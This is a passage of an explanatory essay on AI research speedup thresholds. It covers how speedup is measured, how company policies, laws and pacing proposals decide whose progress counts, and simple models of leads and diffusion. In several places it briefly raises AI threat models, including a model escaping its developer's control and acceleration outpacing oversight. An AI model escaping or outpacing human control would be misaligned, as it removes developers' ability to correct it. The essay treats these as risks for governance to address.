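# Applying AI research speedup thresholds to one developer or to the whole frontier

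## What a research speedup threshold measures, and whose speedup can count

An AI research speedup threshold is a rule that takes effect when AI makes AI research some multiple faster, for example twice as fast. Some AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies, and policy writers have proposed others. Developers already use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and the concern behind the thresholds is that this could create a feedback loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems could produce software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which then improve the software again. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive sooner, while the people and institutions that have to respond to them keep working at their old speed.

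Only a handful of companies train models at or near the highest capability level of the day. One of these frontier developers may double its pace of research while the others barely change, and it may not be the one with the best models. So anyone who writes a threshold for "AI research at 2x" also has to decide whose research the threshold covers.

### Research at 2x

AI research speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated baseline period. If a developer's models gained ten points a year on some capability scale during the baseline period and now gain twenty, its speedup is 2, meaning it makes two years of baseline progress in one year. Speedup doesn't measure how capable the models are, so a developer with mediocre models can have a higher speedup than the developer with the best ones.

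A threshold must also specify how long the multiple has to hold. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, measures software progress, which comes from better algorithms and data rather than more hardware. Suppose the computing power a lab needs to train a model of a given ability used to halve every year. The lab would reach Davidson's 2x threshold by cutting that requirement eightfold in 18 months, which is three halvings, or three years' worth of progress at the old rate. Davidson asks for three years' worth because a shorter burst could be a fluke, but he would accept one year's worth in six months where AI is very likely the cause.

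Most of the recent evidence uses a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare candidates who sat different papers. This method places models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so, according to the explanatory note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can get a score even if it took only some of the tests.

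Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and covers unreleased models. A companion note, *Epoch AI*, gives its size as roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few data points connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores should not be compared. The unreleased models make a real difference to the measured speedup. Anthropic published a speedup of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and the outside evaluator METR later arrived at 1.9 because it had data from newer models still inside the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

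Both indices favour tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that its figure could therefore exaggerate the true improvement. A more basic problem with such ratios is that gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as one lower down, and that equality comes from the statistical model. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in another measure, the length of task that a model can complete, it first took logarithms so that progress followed a roughly straight line. On the raw lengths, the same steady progress would look like continual acceleration.

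### Uplift, speedup and the part due to AI

Reports that AI makes research "many times faster" often describe researcher uplift, which is how much more work a researcher gets done with AI. Uplift usually exceeds the resulting research speedup because research also needs computing power for experiments. A researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time still has to run experiments on the same chips.

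Kwa (2026) works through the conversion with Anthropic's figures. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI sped up nothing else. Under a standard economic model of production, uplift is then the code multiple raised to the power of coding's share of time: the square root of 8, or 2.83. To get from uplift to research speedup he borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which *S* is the research speedup, *U* the researcher uplift and *C* the multiple by which computing power has grown:

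$$S = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 1.77, so eight times the code output yields less than twice the research speed. A speedup of 2 requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa presents all this as his own opinion, says that others at METR disagree, and lists reasons to distrust the eightfold figure, such as AI writing longer code for the same job. The exponents are also debatable, but any exponent between zero and one still puts code output above uplift and uplift above speedup.

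A threshold may count only the AI-attributable speedup, the part that comes from using AI in research rather than from more computing power, staff or data. Anthropic's 2x threshold does this. As quoted by Kwa, it is a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". Kwa shows that the AI-attributable part can be much smaller than the total speedup. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, the formula would put research at 5.1 times its old pace, but the AI-attributable part would only just have reached 2. The 5.1 is probably too high because it makes no allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find, but the gap between the two numbers would remain. Davidson requires only that the faster progress be plausibly due to AI, and says a lab that sees the doubling should pause, at least for a while, to find out whether AI caused it.

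Figures for all three quantities are available for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times its unaided level, while benchmark scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, the speedup attributable to AI is about 1.7.

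The same company, in the same month, therefore has an uplift of 12, a speedup of 1.9 and an AI-attributable speedup of 1.7. The last two are below a threshold of 2. The uplift figure deserves little weight because it came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR called such answers very weak evidence. Even if the uplift really were 12, Greenblatt's formula would give a speedup of only 3.9 with computing power held fixed.

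### Two baselines, two multiples

The baseline for a speedup is a past rate of progress, either the developer's own or the whole field's. The choice of baseline can determine whether the speedup crosses the threshold.

Suppose the best score in the field used to rise by 12 points a year. Developer A used to gain 8 points a year and now gains 18, so its speedup is 2.25 against its own past rate and 1.5 against the field's. Developer B used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 24, so its speedup is 1.6 against its own past rate and 2 against the field's. If the threshold is 2, only A meets it when each developer is compared with its own past rate, even though B is now improving faster. Only B meets it when both are compared with the field's past rate.

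The effect also appears in METR's estimates. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 on the company's own models and 1.4 once METR included models from all developers.

The choice of baseline years matters as much as the choice of company. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, so a developer improving at twice the later rate on that index would be improving at nearly four times the earlier one. Davidson uses the pace of 2020–23 as his baseline, while METR uses the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, so "2x" in his note and "2x" in METR's assessment refer to different rates of progress. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a slow baseline inflates every multiple measured against it.

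### Three rules and a fourth reading

Once everyone has agreed on a measure and a baseline, there are still several ways to turn many developers' speedups into one decision.

Under an any-developer rule, the threshold is met when at least one frontier developer's speedup reaches the multiple. A leading-developer rule counts only the speedup of the developer with the most capable models. A frontier-average rule uses the mean speedup across frontier developers, weighted equally or by something like computing power.

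A fourth reading is frontier pace, the rate at which the best score held by any developer rises. A trailing developer has no effect on it, however fast it improves, until its score becomes the best, so frontier pace is not an average, though people easily mistake it for one. It also doesn't track any single company, because the record changes hands. In Epoch AI's list of the best models without a separate reasoning stage, Anthropic held the top ECI score with 130.0 in June 2024, Google DeepMind took it with 132.7 in September, and Anthropic took it back with 134.3 in October.

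All four readings depend on which companies belong to "the frontier", which can mean the developers of one country or of the whole world. Even a national frontier is hard to define. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, although its parent company is American, so a rule for American developers that used the table's country labels would leave out one of the strongest.

### An invented example with five developers

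Suppose the threshold is 2 and the world has five frontier developers, all with the same past rate of progress, so one baseline applies to all of them. Developer A has the best models and a speedup of 1.4. Developer B is three baseline months behind A, meaning three months of progress at the old pace, and has a speedup of 2.2. Developers C, D and E also trail A, with speedups of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1.

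| Reading | Value | Fires at 2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any-developer rule | 2.2 (B) | Yes |
| Leading-developer rule | 1.4 (A) | No |
| Frontier-average rule, equal weights | 1.44 | No |
| Frontier pace | 1.4 | No |

If the other four stayed unchanged, B would have to raise its speedup from 2.2 to 5 to bring the unweighted mean up to 2. For a weighted mean to reach 2 at B's present speedup, B would have to carry about 79 percent of the total weight, with the others sharing the rest equally.

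The frontier pace stays at 1.4 until B overtakes A, which takes a little under four months at constant rates. After that, B is the leading developer, so the frontier moves at B's pace of 2.2.

The result can also depend on which countries a rule covers. If B is in one country and the other four developers are in another, an any-developer rule that covers only the second country would count no speedup above 1.4, and the mean speedup there would be 1.25.

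### Who acts, who reports, and how early

The choice of rule determines who must act. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic's own research makes two years of progress in one, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Only the developer itself can do these things. Under an any-developer rule, B is the one that must act in the example, though a government could still choose to put duties on the other four. An average doesn't identify a specific developer, so whoever adopts one must say separately what each company has to do when the threshold is crossed.

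Reporting duties differ just as much. An average requires a figure from every developer, including E, which has hardly sped up. A leading-developer rule requires the leader's figure and a trustworthy ranking that includes unreleased models. Outsiders can estimate frontier pace from public scores, but only for models that the public can test. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that outside observers struggle to tell how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the frontier labs. He also defends withholding the details of what drives the speedup, partly because they could help other developers go faster.

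Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on AI research automation, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. That would ease the worry about secrets. But if a government received only an aggregate speedup, an official in the example would see 1.44 and could not tell that B existed.

The measures also differ in when they trigger. The any-developer rule triggers while B is still behind A, whereas the leading-developer rule triggers only when B overtakes A. Frontier pace can trigger later still, because it has to be measured over some period. Over the first twelve months of the example, with A ahead at the start and B ahead for the rest, it is 1.95. The average stays at 1.44 as long as the five speedups don't change.

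## What company policies, laws and proposals say about whose speedup counts

Companies write speedup thresholds into policies that bind only themselves, so they rarely state whose progress counts. Readers often have to infer this from a pronoun or a date, and the answer can change between versions of a policy.

### Anthropic: from the world's best model to "our AI progress"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, has included some form of the doubling since October 2024. The early wording applied to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected that model's effective training compute growing as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective training compute combines the computing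 power used for training with the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic put the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

This threshold applied to the pace of the whole frontier. Under a literal reading, a rival could have met it even if Anthropic's own research had not sped up.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new threshold described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. A company doesn't cross the threshold just because its researchers get twice as much done.

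The baseline in that wording must be the field's, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has no progress of its own from 2018 to compare with. The early baseline also makes the threshold easier to reach. With the acceleration that Epoch AI found after April 2024, progress is already 1.9 times as fast as in a baseline period ending in early 2024, whatever the cause. If the threshold didn't require AI to be the cause, bigger computers and new training methods could have brought it close to being met.

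The wording that Kwa quotes does require AI to cause the speedup, and it changes the measure to a doubling of the pace of "our AI progress". Read naturally, "our" means that Anthropic now compares its own progress with its own past. The quoted phrase gives no dates for this comparison, and METR's baseline starts six years later than the one in the February wording. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

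Suppose that, in the invented example with five developers, developer B had adopted Anthropic's policy. B trails A and has a speedup of 2.2. Under the 2024 wording, B's acceleration would have had no effect until B overtook A. Under the wording that Kwa quotes, B would cross the threshold at once if AI accounted for enough of the 2.2. Anthropic has in effect moved from a frontier-pace rule to an any-developer rule that covers only itself. Other companies would be covered only if they adopted similar wording.

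Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but it acknowledged that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Since late April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

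An outside reviewer can disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not say firmly whether they had, even with extensive access to internal data.

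Crossing the threshold leads mostly to protective measures and published documents. Besides the security and monitoring that Rodriguez describes, under version 3 of the policy the company also publishes safety roadmaps with detailed goals and risk reports that quantify the danger from its models. The April revision states that Anthropic may still pause development even where the policy does not require it.

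### OpenAI: a fivefold pace, sustained for months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, called High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures researcher uplift, using OpenAI's own researchers and baseline. If such an assistant doubled what each researcher got done, the research speedup would be only about 1.5 by Greenblatt's formula, with computing power unchanged. OpenAI could therefore reach High well before it reached Anthropic's doubling.

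OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, stands for fully automated AI research, and a model can meet it in two ways. It can be a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. Or it can cause a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months, which OpenAI calls the lagging indicator. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

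By Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold speedup takes an uplift of about 19 with computing power held fixed, compared with 3.5 for a twofold speedup. The requirement that the pace hold for several months delays the signal further. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it could confirm the crossing. The leading indicator could be met sooner because it depends on what an agent can do rather than on a measured rate, but OpenAI would then have to establish that the agent was superhuman at research.

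The definition refers only to equivalent progress in 2024, so the baseline could be OpenAI's own progress or the whole field's, though the o1 and o3 example points to OpenAI's own. The choice of baseline affects the size of the multiple but not which company's models count. The framework covers the models that OpenAI builds, so a rival that reached a fivefold pace would not push OpenAI over the threshold.

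At the High threshold, OpenAI must have stronger security controls. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Development can then resume even if the pace hasn't fallen. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same advisory group and board committee as still in place in November.

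OpenAI's thresholds may change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, a separate category from self-improvement.

### Google DeepMind and Forethought

The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. These are levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google working to improve AI, at comparable cost.

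The automation level concerns Google's own teams. The acceleration level leaves unclear whose progress counts, because "AI progress" could mean progress in Google's models or in everybody's. If Google's progress speeds up only enough to keep pace with a faster field, the level applies on either reading. If a rival's tools speed up the field while Google's own research stays at its old pace, the level could apply only on the field-wide reading, and it would then be odd to treat a Google model as the cause.

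Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed a threshold of three times a lab's own software progress. Davidson's later note lowered the multiple to two and still applied it to a single lab.

| Threshold | Whose progress | Baseline | Multiple | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 wording | The world's most capable model | Field, 2018–2024 | 2 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards |
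| Anthropic, wording quoted by Kwa | Anthropic | Its own past, on the natural reading | 2, attributable to AI | Anthropic, with outside review | Security, monitoring and risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | None; the effect of one skilled assistant each | OpenAI's leadership, on its advisory group's recommendation | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI's models | 2024, apparently OpenAI's own | 5, for several months, or a superhuman research agent | As for High | Halt until Critical safeguards are specified |
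| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Unclear | Historical rates | "Substantially" faster, with no binding figure | Google DeepMind | Tighter security and review of safeguards |
| Davidson's proposal | One lab's software | 2020–23 | 2 | The lab | Pause, at least to find the cause |

### When a rival's conduct changes a company's duties

A rival's speedup does not clearly trigger any current company threshold. Companies consider rivals later, when they work out what crossing a threshold obliges them to do.

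Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Fortune (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with commitments to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts.

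A policy that combines a threshold on a developer's own speedup with a condition about its own lead requires the strongest response, a pause, only when a developer that has crossed the threshold is also well ahead. Suppose all five developers in the invented example had such a policy. B has crossed the threshold, but it is three months behind A, so it need not pause. A is ahead, but its speedup is only 1.4, which is below the threshold. No developer has to pause, which is odd given that B is moving at more than double its old pace. B would still have to meet the policy's security and monitoring requirements.

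Under the "marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without adopting comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. The adjustment covers only the capability area concerned, so a rival's weak safeguards on biological weapons would not let OpenAI relax its safeguards on AI self-improvement.

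The clause could matter a good deal for a speedup threshold, because a halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and a lower standard of adequacy could shorten it. One careless rival would be enough for the clause to apply. Anthropic's lead condition can also depend on a single rival, since one close competitor removes the lead however slowly the rest of the field moves. Under both policies, one other developer can cause a company's duties to be relaxed, but fast-moving rivals cannot trigger those duties, however many there are.

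In February 2025, Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did so.

There is a reasonable case for such conditions when the danger comes from the most capable model in the world, because a company that stops while an equally capable and less careful rival continues reduces that danger by little or nothing. The case is much weaker for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because a rival's recklessness does not make the company's own laboratory any safer. OpenAI cites a danger of this second kind in explaining its Critical threshold, warning that a major acceleration could outpace its current oversight practices, so that it would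 fail to identify and contain new risks, including risks to human control of the system.

Checking the conditions also requires information that companies mostly lack. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. Such a company would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker. It would have almost as much trouble establishing how far ahead it is when rivals do not release their best models.

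Both companies have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, despite the real competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well it acts as its developers intend). Neither company said it delayed because it had crossed a speedup threshold. The episodes show that a firm will sometimes accept the disadvantage of acting alone, though a delay of about six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt.

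### Laws attach duties to each large developer or model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using their models internally.

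These duties don't depend on how fast research is going. If all five developers in the example were large enough, E, with a speedup of 1.1, would have the same duties as B, with 2.2, and all five would keep those duties even if progress stopped.

California's SB 53 can give legal force to a company's own threshold. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow that framework. A speedup threshold would therefore be enforceable if the company included it in the framework, but not if it appeared only in a separate voluntary policy. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law leaves developers to decide whether a threshold applies to their own speedup or to the whole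 frontier's, and so far they have mostly chosen their own.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires each large developer to publish its safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also has no requirement triggered by AI research speedup, whether at one developer or across the frontier.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to individual models with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unusually, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the rest of the field, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose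 models. The standard therefore rises as the frontier advances. But it applies to how capable a model is, so a frontier that advanced twice as fast would not by itself add any duty.

The code of practice that accompanies the EU rules lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. Developers that have signed the code must therefore consider research automation one model at a time, but the code sets no speedup multiple at which they must act.

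### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should decide whom to cover based on the company rather than the model or its use. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion.

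They argue partly that training compute is becoming a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers can improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more computing power on each answer, so a model below a compute threshold may be more capable than one above it. Legislators therefore have to keep changing the threshold. A company's research spending is steadier and easier to verify, and a threshold based on it doesn't cover a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

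The other part is that some risks come from how a company operates. Testing a single released model won't reveal whether the company guards its models against theft, lets employees raise concerns or watches what its systems do internally. It won't reveal AI research speedup either, because that depends on how the company's models, researchers and chips work together over months, often with models that the company hasn't released. Under a rule attached to one model, it would be hard to tell which model had caused the acceleration, especially if a company used several at once.

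A regulator who accepts all this still has to choose a rule for counting speedup, because deciding which companies have a duty doesn't settle what event brings it into force. A law could require every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to tighten its security once any one of them doubles its research pace, or once their average pace doubles. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about whom to regulate, and it supports the first trigger only where the risk in question also comes from inside one company. Their approach does make every counting rule easier to administer, because a regulator who already supervises each company can ask it for its speedup.

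Spending is an imperfect guide to which companies belong in such a group, though. AI research speedup lets a developer make more progress with the same money, so a company below the spending threshold might become dangerous because of the acceleration the rule is meant to catch. A government could address this by also including companies on another basis, such as how capable their models are.

### Proposals for pacing the frontier

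Since the autumn of 2026 the debate has turned to "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in that debate, in his introduction to an argument about pacing by Fist and others at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Curbing this use of AI could mean limiting each company's use of its own models or limiting how fast the whole frontier moves, and a proposal to do one may not achieve the other.

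In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), combines measures for the whole frontier with measures for individual developers. His September plan called for companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. It also called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second step would govern the pace of the whole frontier, but the legislation he outlined in November would act on individual companies and models.

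One of its five principles is a speed limit on AI improving itself. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Such a limit does not require anyone to measure a speedup. If only the newest model could help build its successor, and every successor was itself a new frontier model, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, even if building each one took no time. OpenAI's example of a Critical pace, one generation every four weeks, comes to thirteen a year. Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, which InfoCom points out is shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Under the same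 assumptions, that wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it could not rule out the Critical pace.

In reality, older models would still help with research during the wait, so the rule would restrain the feedback loop without capping research speed. It would also apply equally to slow and fast developers, so Developer E would wait as long as B. But B might not have to wait at all if "frontier model" meant only a model better than every existing one. B could then use each new model immediately until it overtook A.

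Amodei's fifth principle ties the pace of development to progress on safeguards. The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities exceeded certain limits and safety and security had not improved to match. These limits depend on a model's capabilities, so developers would reach them at different times, normally the leader first.

Two of Amodei's arguments bear on whether to count one developer or all of them. InfoCom reports his view that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, which is a reason to make rules for every developer and not to rely on an average. In the essay he also accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. If the leader speeds up the others, its own speedup helps predict the whole field's future pace, so it makes sense to watch the leader closely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second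 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes from the same premise that Anthropic's strategy of leading on safety induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well.

Amodei also relies on a lead, but one between countries. He says the world must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and argues that stricter export controls would preserve America's lead over China and so give American companies room to be more careful. This condition resembles the one in Anthropic's policy, with countries in place of companies. He doesn't specify how large the lead must be or how much slowing it would allow.

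OpenAI's statement from the end of November proposes that all developers share a set of capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower perplexity meaning better prediction. To cross the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

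Every developer would face these thresholds, but not at the same time. In the example, A would reach them first, and B's faster research would bring no new duty until B's models reached the same level. OpenAI wants common standards so that a more cautious company does not fall behind its competitors. A capability level serves that purpose well because it treats equally capable models alike, however fast their developers have progressed. The proposal does not specify a speedup multiple or a baseline. However, OpenAI has published its own perplexity over time, and if other developers did the same, using the same test text and scoring method, outsiders could calculate how fast each was improving.

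*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures, uses a different unit, the jurisdiction. A national rule suits a government that can give orders only to its own companies. But it leaves out developers abroad, so the government has to consider the size of the foreign threat separately, as Amodei does in his argument about China.

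## What models of leads and diffusion predict

One developer's speedup can change the pace of the whole frontier in two ways. The developer may take the lead and raise the best score, or its rivals may adopt its techniques and tools (diffusion). A threshold applied to one developer and one applied to the whole frontier will soon give similar answers if diffusion is fast, but they can give different answers for years if it is slow.

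### A race without copying

With capability measured in baseline months, a developer at 2x gains two per calendar month. Let a follower trail the leader by *G* baseline months, with the leader running at speed *r*, the follower at speed *s*, and neither learning anything from the other. If *s* is larger than *r*, the follower catches up after

$$\frac{G}{s-r}\ \text{months}.$$

In the invented example with five developers, B would overtake A in 3/(2.2 − 1.4), or 3.75, months. When the two speeds are close, a small error in either one changes the answer a lot. If B's speed were 1.5, it would need 30 months, and an error of 0.1 in that speed could halve the time or mean that B never overtakes A.

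If the leader's speedup *r* exceeds its rivals' speedup *s*, its lead grows by *r* − *s* baseline months each month. A leader at 2x gains twelve baseline months each year on rivals that stay at 1x. The mean measured speedup across that leader and four such rivals stays at 1.2x even as the lead grows.

### When followers copy the leader

Leaders can't keep everything to themselves. Staff change employers, researchers publish, and rivals study the models that a company releases. A simple way to represent this is to let the follower close a fraction 1/*T* of the gap each month, on top of its own research:

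$$\frac{dG}{dt} = r - s - \frac{G}{T}$$

A larger *T* means slower diffusion. If both developers did their own research at the same speed, about 37 percent of any gap would remain after *T* months. If the leader is faster, the gap settles where copying exactly offsets the leader's extra speed:

$$G = T(r-s)$$

With *T* = 6, *r* = 2 and *s* = 1, that is six baseline months. Each month, the follower now gains one baseline month from its own research and one from copying, so its measured progress is 2x even though its own AI contributes no speedup.

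If the two developers start level, the follower's measured speed rises gradually, to 1.4 after three months, 1.6 after six and 1.9 after a year. It approaches 2 but never reaches it. If the leader ran at 2.2 instead, the follower would pass 2 after a little under eleven months. A company that was merely imitating would then cross a threshold on observed progress, but not one on AI-attributable speedup. Under Davidson's proposal, an imitator whose progress doubled would have to pause at least until it had found the cause.

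Copying also changes what an average measures. Suppose AI gives a leader a speedup of 2.5 and four followers a speedup of 1, all five start level, and *T* is still 6. The mean observed speedup starts at 1.3 and passes 2 after a little over five months, but the mean AI-attributable speedup stays at 1.3. Averaging observed speedups therefore mostly delays crossing a threshold of 2, while averaging AI-attributable speedups can prevent it.

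"Attributable" is ambiguous here because the leader's AI may have discovered the techniques that the follower copies. The follower would not slow down if it stopped using AI in its own research, but it would if the leader stopped using AI. If a policy is meant to count only speedup from a developer's own use of AI, its text should specify that.

Diffusion helps a fast follower too. With *T* = 6, B would overtake A after about 2.9 months rather than 3.75. A would then start copying B, and A's measured speed would climb from 1.4 towards 2.2.

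The weakest part of this model is its assumption that *T* is constant. *T* lengthens when the leader becomes more secretive and shortens when AI helps engineers reproduce a rival's methods. A follower that is very far behind may also lack the staff or chips to absorb techniques in proportion to the gap.

### Calendar months and baseline months

People usually state a lead in calendar months, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the gap is *G* baseline months, this lag is *G*/*r* once the leader has covered the whole gap at speed *r*. A gap of six baseline months is a lag of six calendar months when the leader runs at 1x and three when it runs at 2x. The rival seems to have halved its lag without getting any closer in capability. Even if the gap had grown to nine baseline months, the lag would appear to shrink, from six calendar months to 4.5.

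The lead can also be measured forward, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A follower that runs at 1x and copies nothing needs six months, although the leader was at the follower's level only three months ago.

With copying, the calendar lag settles at *T*(1 − *s*/*r*), which is always less than *T*. The capability gap has no such ceiling. These are the settled values for *T* = 6 and *s* = 1:

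| Leader's speed | Gap in baseline months | Lag in calendar months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 144 | 5.8 |

In the last row, the follower is less than six months behind by the calendar but twelve years behind in capability. A government that relied on calendar lags would see little difference between the last two rows.

The gap can also widen when the developers are equally good and nothing leaks. Suppose a developer's speed depends only on its own models and doubles every six months, and a second developer follows the same path three months later. The gap is about 2.5 baseline months when the leader is at 1x and about 10 a year later, when the leader is at 4x, while the lag is still three calendar months. The second developer crosses every threshold three months after the first, so the choice between counting one and counting both would change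 the date by three months at most. The choice matters much more when developers are on different paths, as A and B are.

### How far ahead forecasters expect the leader to get

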